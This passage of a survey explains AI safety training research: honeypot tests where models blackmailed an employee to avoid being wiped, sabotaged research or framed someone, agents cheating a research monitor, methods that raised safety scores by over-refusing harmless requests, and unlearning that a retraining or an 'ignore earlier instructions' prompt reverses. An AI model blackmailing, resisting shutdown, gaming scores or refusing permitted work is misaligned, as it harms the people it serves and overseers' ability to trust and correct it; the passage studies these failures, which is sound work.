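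In reinforcement learning, the developer can put the risk score itself into the reward. Training then raises the average of a usefulness score, minus one penalty for risk and another for drifting away from the original model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[u(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

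Here $D$ is the set of training requests, $y$ is a reply sampled from the current model, $u$ is the usefulness score, $s$ is the detector's risk score, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are the weights of the two penalties. Without the factor $\beta$, the average of the last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the current model gives the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two diverge. Without this term, training can favor replies that happen to score well and damage the model's other abilities.

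For any request in $D$, the probabilities that maximise $J$ are a reweighted version of the original ones:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{u(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponential is never zero, so a finite penalty can make a harmful reply very unlikely but not impossible. Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, all replies are equally useful, the detector scores harmful replies 1 and harmless ones 0, and $\lambda/\beta$ is 5. The ideal retrained model then fails about once in 15,000 replies. If the detector misses one harmful reply in 20 and scores it 0, the model fails about once in 1,750 replies, and nearly nine in ten of those failures are ones the detector misses, which a larger penalty would not reduce.

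The formula also covers only the requests in $D$. The model's response to any other request depends on how changes to billions of shared weights carry over, which developers have to find out by experiment.

### Training on near-copies of the test

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic showed that models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions when a fictional scenario gave them an incentive to. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it offers the model a harmful way to achieve its assigned goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this behaviour. It mostly reports an average over three honeypots, in which a model could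 blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues first looked for the cause of the failures. Almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They concluded that in other settings the model relied on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

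The obvious correction was to train the model on scenarios like those in the tests. The team had Claude write tens of thousands with the same structure, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not use the unethical method. The average rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

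The team then gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote the examples, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training. The assistant in the transcripts still declined the harmful option, but it also explained what would be wrong with it. Training on the best version of these transcripts brought the rate down to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data, to 85 million tokens, brought it to about 1%.

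Direct training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment that Kutasov and colleagues had kept out of the training, so the correction looks nearly complete only on the honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

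Much of the problem therefore remained after the correction, although most of the warning signs were gone. For a developer, this can be worse than an obvious failure, because the test that first detected the problem no longer detects it.

### Teaching the reasons

The team had more success with examples that look nothing like the honeypots. In these, a person asks for advice about a dilemma of their own, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude has no tools, and nobody threatens to replace it. In one example, the designer of a power grid's cyber defences asks how much of the network an automated system should be able to shut down without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but declines to name a figure, because it thinks the grid's operators and leadership should decide.

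Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the honeypot rate as much as training on the 85 million tokens of near-copies had. The model trained on advice also scored best overall on an older version of the held-out assessment, ahead of the original Claude Sonnet 4 and the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of near-copies.

The two datasets differ in the quality of their answers as well as in the situations they cover, so comparing them can't establish that distance from the test is what helped. Claude had written the advice in several steps, and in the last one it revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's intended character and values. The near-copies had gone through no comparable revision. When the team skipped this step for the advice, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no correction. The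 experiment does show that well-reasoned answers in one setting can change behaviour in a very different one.

Kutasov and colleagues also took a pre-trained model, trained it further on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and then gave it a little ordinary chat training. None of the stories targeted the honeypots, and many were about ordinary situations such as a difficult conversation. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% above because it counts only blackmail and because these models had not been through Claude's full safety training. The rate was still falling at the largest amount of text the team tried, about 350 million tokens. The team isn't sure what the stories need to contain. It wrote many of them to show psychological skills such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but acknowledges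 that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work as well.

Developers usually follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, which could undo it. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had first trained on the documents, and put all four through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The models that started out better stayed better. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was itself meant to make the models safer, so it was unlikely to push them back towards blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would protect a model whose later training rewards cheating, and they did not run a recovery test on the corrected models.

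They also note that their tests cover a finite set of situations, so Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the agentic tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in others. Anthropic found new kinds of failure in later models in the summer of 2026. They experimented mainly on small and mid-sized Claude models, can't fully explain why documents work better than chats for teaching the constitution, and warn that other companies may get different results. A model can also recognise that it is being tested, which would make any of these failure rates lower than the rate in actual use.

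### The same examples, different lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Model Spec Midtraining* that reasons matter so much because examples alone leave the lesson ambiguous. They first trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents explaining why an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations fitted both sets of values equally well and stated neither.

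Li and colleagues call the document stage midtraining, because it comes between pre-training and fine-tuning. They then tried it on two Alibaba models, using tests of agentic misalignment like Anthropic's. The documents discussed a specification that explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. Fine-tuning used only short, single-exchange conversations.

| Model | No correction | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
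|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Midtraining or fine-tuning alone did much worse than the two combined. After midtraining, a model also needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach the same result.

The team also compared specifications that shared the same five rules. One added the reasons for each rule, and another, of the same total length, added more detailed sub-rules. Both additions lowered the rate of harmful behaviour, but the reasons did more to stop models from misusing their safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this misuse fell from 20% to 2% with the reasons and to 12% with the sub-rules.

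The advantage of midtraining may not last with more fine-tuning data. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without midtraining, provided the examples included written reasoning. Both approaches had brought the rate close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference. The documents were also closer to the test than the cheese experiment might suggest, because the specification addressed the same motives that the test scenarios provoke. The result doesn't independently confirm *Teaching Claude Why*, because the two teams overlap and used the same family of tests, but it does extend the finding to models that Anthropic didn't build.

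### Ten failures, 1,601 methods

Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more kinds of failure and used software agents to do the research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system of this sort, which reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a disguised harmful request) with little human help. In the newer study, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and submitted the code to a monitoring model for approval. The agent then trained a small open model of 2 to 7 billion weights for about half an hour, received its scores, and started again. The agents could not use a stronger model to write training data, so most methods used the small model's own answers.

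The score they tried to raise was the closed fraction, the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method covers:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The best possible score on every benchmark is 1. On a benchmark for hallucination (claims that a source document doesn't support), the untrained model scored 0.577, leaving a gap of 0.423. If a correction raised the score to 0.75, it would close 0.173/0.423, or 41%, of that gap, and the model would still be 0.25 below the best possible score.

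Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the benchmarks' closed fractions, so an agent can't score well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others. For two benchmarks, the geometric mean is the square root of the product. Closed fractions of 81% and 9% average 45%, but their geometric mean is 27%, and it would be zero if either fraction were zero.

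The per-failure results come from another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). The last column gives the new material in the held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw.

| Failure | Gap closed | Gap remaining | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 4% | Choices between reward and ethics in text games |
| Deception | 82% | 18% | New incentives to deceive |
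| Prompt injection | 79% | 21% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 33% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | 40% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 43% | An unseen regulation, the EU's GDPR |
| Power seeking | 41% | 59% | Unseen games |
| Hallucination | 40% | 60% | Checking summaries against sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 61% | Science questions |
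| Sycophancy | 26% | 74% | A new dataset with repeated pushback |

(Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, and prompt injection means obeying an instruction hidden in material that the model is processing.)

For four of the ten failures, then, more than half of the gap remained even on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising. An average can also hide large differences between benchmarks. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its geometric mean across all three was 26%, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third.

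These figures probably overstate how well the methods work, because most are the best of about 150 noisy scores, and the best of that many tends to be partly luck. For each failure, the team also chose the model with the most room to improve, so the results may not apply to a model that has already had extensive safety training.

### Whether the gains carried over

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The team chose each held-out benchmark, usually an existing public one, to test the same mechanism in new material. The deception benchmark tests whether a model lies under pressure. Lying because someone instructs it to is a different problem, and the benchmark could not show whether the correction helps with it.

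An automated audit called Petri tested the corrected models on inputs further from the training material. One language model invents a new scenario and tries to provoke the failure in a conversation of one, three or five turns with the corrected model. A judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Corrected models did better than untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length.

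The amount of improvement varied widely. In three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect score of 1. The score for deception fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way, even though the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. This comparison is rough because an audit score isn't a failure rate. In both cases, a mid-ranked method did almost as well in the audit as the top-ranked one, so most of the later progress on the benchmarks brought little improvement in new conversations. The lowest-ranked deception method audited had a slightly positive benchmark score, but it produced a model that was more deceptive than the untrained one.

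The methods also worked when the team repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though these still had at most 14 billion weights. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on these examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the 65% is based on the audit score, which the agent optimised directly.

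The clearest evidence on transfer comes from a run in which the agents had only one benchmark to improve. Their best method for prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated this for jailbreaks with three larger teams of agents, each working on a different benchmark, and all three made progress on their own. On refusal benchmarks the teams had not seen, the winning methods changed the score by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

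Many methods improved their scores by refusing more requests. On one of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. The most extreme method answered only 6% of harmless requests. This also happened in a week-long run that targeted ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The version with the highest safety score, 48 out of 100, refused too many harmless requests, and the best acceptable version scored 22.

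Corrections that passed the checks also lowered scores for following instructions. These scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could miss a noticeable decline.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, while others had copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods produced a reported result, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent sabotages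 it, because so much of the work is hard to check.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the deception gap across several runs, compared with 20% for proposals from six human researchers. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, so the difference is stronger evidence that repeated attempts help than that the agents have better ideas. Nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would go through next.

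### Correcting one region or one batch

A more targeted correction can limit side effects. An ordinary safety reward applies to a whole picture, so fine-tuning on it may change the composition or make the model ignore part of the prompt. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025), a method for image generators, instead uses the safety score to mark the regions that cause the problem, such as the part of a picture that shows violence. It then trains the model to change those regions while keeping the rest close to what the original model would have produced. The method suits failures that appear in a specific part of a picture. It cannot mark a region for a stereotype that shows up only across many pictures, like the surplus of men that Sagar and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion. Training also does not target any part of a picture that the detector overlooks.

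Developers can also intervene during training. *MASCRDM* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of five software agents that monitors fine-tuning for bias and discrimination, using rules that legal experts drew from AI laws. One agent plans the checks. Three look for risk in the training data, the model's internal structure and its loss. The fifth traces the likely cause of an alert and suggests a remedy. When the data agent flags an example in the current batch, the system either rewrites it or gives it less weight, so the developer doesn't have to discard the whole batch.

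To check the loss, the system compares sentences that differ only in whether they mention a social group. For a stereotyped sentence $S$ and its neutral version $N$, the risk is

$$R^S = \text{NLL}^N - \text{NLL}^S$$

where NLL is the average negative log-probability per token. If it is 2.1 for the neutral sentence and 1.9 for the stereotyped one, the gap is 0.2, which means that the model finds the stereotyped sentence about 22% more probable per token. Any gap above zero triggers an alert. This avoids hiding one bad case in a good average, but even a model with no systematic bias would show small gaps in both directions, so some pair of sentences would nearly always trigger one.

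The paper reports that Qwen and Llama models complied better on a test of discrimination and bias, with reasonable language performance. Early correction is appealing because the model never finishes learning from the flagged examples, but this doesn't ensure that the improvement carries over to new inputs. For example, a model could treat all these sentence pairs equally and still rank job applicants unfairly.

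### When a narrow fix is enough

Across these studies, variety and good reasons predict transfer better than the number of examples or their resemblance to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found further evidence for variety when they added tool descriptions and more complicated standing instructions to reinforcement-learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in a plain chat. The user's request stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the model improved faster on the honeypots. The run by Chen and colleagues with a single benchmark also suggests that variety helps, although it varied what the agents were optimising and not the training data directly.

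The number of examples was less strongly linked to success. Training set size had almost no correlation with the score for seven of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied. More data did help Kutasov and colleagues, but only after they had improved the answers in it. The evidence that reasons help is weaker than these large effects suggest, because it comes mainly from one company and one family of tests.

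Some corrections only need to carry over to similar inputs. If a shop's chatbot keeps giving the wrong deadline for refunds, the developer can train it on corrected answers about refunds and test it on refund questions it hasn't seen. Kutasov and colleagues also consider it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak. A narrow fix is enough in such cases because the developer can describe nearly all the inputs where the failure matters and keep some of them out of training to test the fix.

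Blackmail in a fictional office is one example of a broader failure, in which an agent harms someone to reach a goal. Nobody can list all the situations where this might happen, so the honeypots were useful only as a sample of them. Once a model had been trained on near-copies of the honeypots, its results on them were no longer good evidence of how it would behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained this way. For later models, it kept scenarios of this kind out of the training data so that the honeypots could again serve as a held-out test.

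## Can knowledge or a concept be deleted from a trained model?

Better training examples change how a model uses its knowledge, but they usually leave the knowledge in the weights. If a chatbot's weights contain knowledge of how to make a toxic gas, someone may get the instructions by finding the right jailbreak or by slightly retraining a copy of the weights, so the developer would prefer to delete that knowledge. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two other uses of deletion, removing private information and removing copyrighted text. The makers of an image generator may also want to delete a particular painter's style. Researchers call this kind of deletion machine unlearning or, for image generators, concept erasure.

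Most methods for removing knowledge from a trained language model have only suppressed it, and a little further training brought it back. Keeping the material out of the training data works much better for facts, but this only corrects the developer's next model.

### What deletion would mean

A model has forgotten something if nobody can distinguish it from a model that never saw the data. The obvious way to get such a model is to remove the data and retrain from scratch. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, distinguish exact unlearning, which aims for the weights that this retraining would have produced, from approximate unlearning, which aims only for similar outputs. Exact unlearning is impractical for a large language model because each deletion could require repeating all of pre-training, so nearly all unlearning of language models is approximate.

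Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal definition of removal for a single fact:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Here $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity gives any information about the other. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 (the correct answer) or 1949. Suppose the correct answer had been 1949, and the developer had trained the model and unlearned the fact in the same way. If the unlearning worked, the final weights would be the same, apart from the randomness of training. A model that has merely learned to refuse the question fails this test, because its weights still depend on the true date. The definition only makes sense for facts that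 are practically impossible to guess, since a model that had never seen the date could still infer that it was not in the Middle Ages.

Deleting a dangerous ability is a less precise goal than erasing a person's data. Someone who asks a company to erase their data can point to particular records, and the right comparison is a model trained without them. No such set of records exists for an ability like weapons design. Lee and colleagues point out that the developer instead collects examples of the ability, which may never have appeared in the training data, and hopes the model loses everything of that kind. The ideal comparison is then what they call an oracle, a model trained on the same data after a perfect filter has removed everything directly related to the ability.

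### Losses that make a model forget

Most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning with two sets of examples. The forget set shows what the model should lose, and the retain set shows what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient difference, minimises

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where both terms on the right are the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. The minus sign turns training around, so that the model becomes worse at predicting the forget set. If $\alpha$ is zero, only this reversed training remains, and the method is called gradient ascent. Its weakness is that the loss on the forget set has no upper limit. The model can always make a text still less likely, and it may damage its other abilities in doing so.

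Negative preference optimisation (NPO) avoids this. It takes the DPO loss from preference training and drops the good reply, leaving only the unwanted text $y$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

As before, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model. This loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as $y$ becomes less likely. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and $y$ is 100 tokens long, then once each token is half as likely as it was in the original model, the gradient is about 0.2% as large as under gradient ascent, so training nearly stops by itself.

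A third method works on the model's activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) appeared in 2024 together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, whose multiple-choice questions test knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Both became standard points of comparison. In simplified form, RMU minimises

$$L(\theta) = \lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

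where $h$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer, $x_f$ is text from the forget set, $x_r$ is text from the retain set, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is a scaling factor. When the model reads about the forbidden subject, its activations move towards $u$, which carries no meaning, and the later layers have nothing useful to work with. On other subjects the activations stay close to those of the original model. Lee and colleagues also use a method called MaxEnt (maximum entropy), which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens when the text comes from the forget set.

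Localised weight editing changes a much smaller part of the model and may need no training at all. Suppose one layer multiplies a list of numbers $k$, which stands for a subject, by a matrix of weights $W$, and the result leads to the unwanted fact. The developer replaces $W$ with the matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in \text{erase}} \lVert W'k_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{keep}} \lVert W'k_j - Wk_j \rVert^2$$

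where $v_i^*$ is the result that the developer wants for subject $i$ instead, for example the one for a neutral subject. The second sum keeps the results for other subjects close to what they were. A formula gives the best $W'$ directly. The method assumes that the developer has found the weights on which the knowledge depends, and a model may hold the same knowledge in several places.

### Testing whether the knowledge comes back

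A model that stops answering questions about viruses may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but no longer output it. Deeb and Roger designed a recovery test to distinguish these possibilities. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the rest. Since learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, retraining can't teach the model the facts in the test. If it gets those facts right again, they must still have been in its weights.

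They mainly tested Llama 3 8B on the years of 20th-century events, on general examination questions and on a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

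For everything the model had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88%, whichever method Deeb and Roger used. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because a model without the knowledge would still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which is still a little over four-fifths of the original model's accuracy above guessing.

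Deeb and Roger made RMU progressively stronger. Even when accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, retraining restored most of the accuracy on the supposedly forgotten years. This suggests that the need to protect the model's other abilities was not the only reason the methods failed.

The methods did better on facts that the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people with random years of birth and then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but for the other two methods it was below 35%, which is close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Some unlearning benchmarks also begin by teaching a model invented facts, so a method may do better on them than it would on knowledge from pre-training.

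The test can prove that knowledge remains in a model, but failing to recover it doesn't prove that it is gone, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts might then not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried one difficult case, in which they trained a model to hide certain birthdays while still giving others. This training lowered accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 98% to 35%, and the test brought it back up to 83%. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't suit an ability like programming, where training on some problems improves performance on others.

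Later work found much the same with NPO. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a test of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on the biology questions in WMDP. After NPO, the model answered 26% correctly, about the same as guessing. Three rounds of retraining on the forget set raised this to 51%, and retraining on 60 examples raised it to 63%. Some of the gain could be new learning, because the retraining used the unlearned material, but 60 examples are very few to learn a subject from.

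The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes another test, in which an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The model's weights had not changed, so it can't have relearned the knowledge. The unlearning must have left the knowledge intact and only blocked access to it.

The survey offers a geometric explanation of why NPO is so easy to reverse. Training moves the weights to a narrow low point of the loss, and a small step in almost any direction leads out again. Some newer methods therefore look for a wide low point, by minimising the loss under the worst small change $\delta$ to the weights:

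$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta + \delta) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the largest change that the method prepares for. Hardening of this general kind helps. In the Zephyr experiment, a different hardened version of NPO held accuracy to 36% after retraining on 60 examples, compared with 63% for the plain version. But Lee and colleagues found that a wide-low-point method also lost much of its effect when they retrained the model for longer. A developer who reports that a model resisted recovery should therefore also report how much retraining it went through.

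*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that results from different papers may not be comparable, because teams have used different models, data, goals and measures. Developers could also examine a model's activations for traces of the deleted knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) proposes such an audit but advises against treating a clean result as proof of deletion, or training a model to pass the audit. Such training might only move the knowledge somewhere the audit doesn't cover.

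### Same answers, different weights

All these methods try to make a model behave as if it didn't know something. Lee and colleagues asked what would happen if one of them succeeded completely. They trained a small language model (100 million weights) on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities nearly matched the oracle's on both Korean and English text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean.

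When both models were retrained on Korean, the bilingual one learned it far faster than the oracle. Its weights still held what it had learned before, although its answers didn't show it. The same thing happened with models that had learned arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted ability. Matching the right outputs is therefore not enough to remove an ability, and a developer who compares only outputs can't tell whether it is still there.

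The same experiment suggested a remedy. Lee and colleagues also trained a new model from random weights to imitate the oracle, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Training one model on the output probabilities of another is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. The new model starts with no knowledge and learns only from the first model's outputs, so it mostly doesn't acquire knowledge hidden in the first model.

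A real developer has no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method (gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU) and then distilled the result into a new model. The new model always resisted relearning much better than the unlearned one, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Its robustness depended on how well the first step had worked. In arithmetic, RMU had left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt, and distillation after RMU gave a less robust model.

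Distilling into an empty model costs almost as much as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ is the strength of the noise. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model is lost. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the noised model to imitate the unlearned model from before the noise was added. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more computation. At the strongest setting, on the language and arithmetic tasks, this method (UNDO) was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training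 data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The gains were smaller on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma-2-2B model, with a mild $\alpha$ of 0.25, to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. Relearning became slower in all the variants they tried, but the model lost an average of 4.88% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A company with more computing power might do better, but the experiment doesn't show this.

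Distillation has helped in other settings too. A developer can instruct a model to act as if it had forgotten something, but *DUET* (2026) shows that a user's prompt can largely undo this. A carefully optimised instruction lowered a model's score on questions about Harry Potter from 39.99 to 4.52, but the score rose to 37.62 when a user's prompt told the model to ignore earlier instructions. A model distilled from the instructed one kept its low score under the same prompt. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a recovery test on a model that answers questions about pictures. Retraining the model on 20% of the forgotten pictures raised its accuracy on questions about them only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

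### Never learning it in the first place

If knowledge is hard to remove, a developer might prefer that the model never learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and lets through those with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small classifier then scores the rest and removes those above a threshold. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

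The unfiltered model answered about 50% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer without being given the question, and added a version in which the answers were not shown side by side. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

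The filtered models also held up under retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over 10,000 steps, and they still performed worse than the unfiltered model. Earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles, not selected for biology, quickly undid circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The same retraining had no effect on the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge for it to uncover.

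O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can retrain a model for a hundred steps could probably continue for thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good training material to be a bigger obstacle, and point out that WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make. How much that protects a model depends on who wants the knowledge and what they can afford.

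The researchers also trained the filtered models on invented documents containing false biology, on the theory that wrong information would be harder to correct than missing information would be to fill in. This didn't work, and it often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because the documents still taught them what biology questions look like.

### Filtering more precisely

A filter that removes whole documents also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%, so more than half of what it removed wasn't hazardous. A model can also learn from text that a filter misses. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional French sentences in the English pages it was trained on.

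Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter individual tokens. Their classifier marks the tokens that belong to an unwanted subject, and training skips them:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. In this version the model still reads the marked tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In a stricter version, a blank symbol replaces them. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, with biology as the neighbouring subject that the model should keep. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents.

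The effect of filtering grew with model size. At the largest size Rathi and Radford tested, 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model needed only about one 7,000th of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about one 30th to match the document-filtered model. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical examinations, and a judge found its answers to patients' questions correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Its scores on other examinations did not clearly decline. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times more robust to hostile retraining than a leading unlearning method.

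Shilov and colleagues use another method, selective gradient masking, which deals better with documents that the filter misclassifies. It lets the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in weights that the developer can delete later. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer. Documents that are clearly about the unwanted subject change only the reserved weights. When the model trains on documents that are clearly about something else, the developer switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them. Documents that are hard to classify can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

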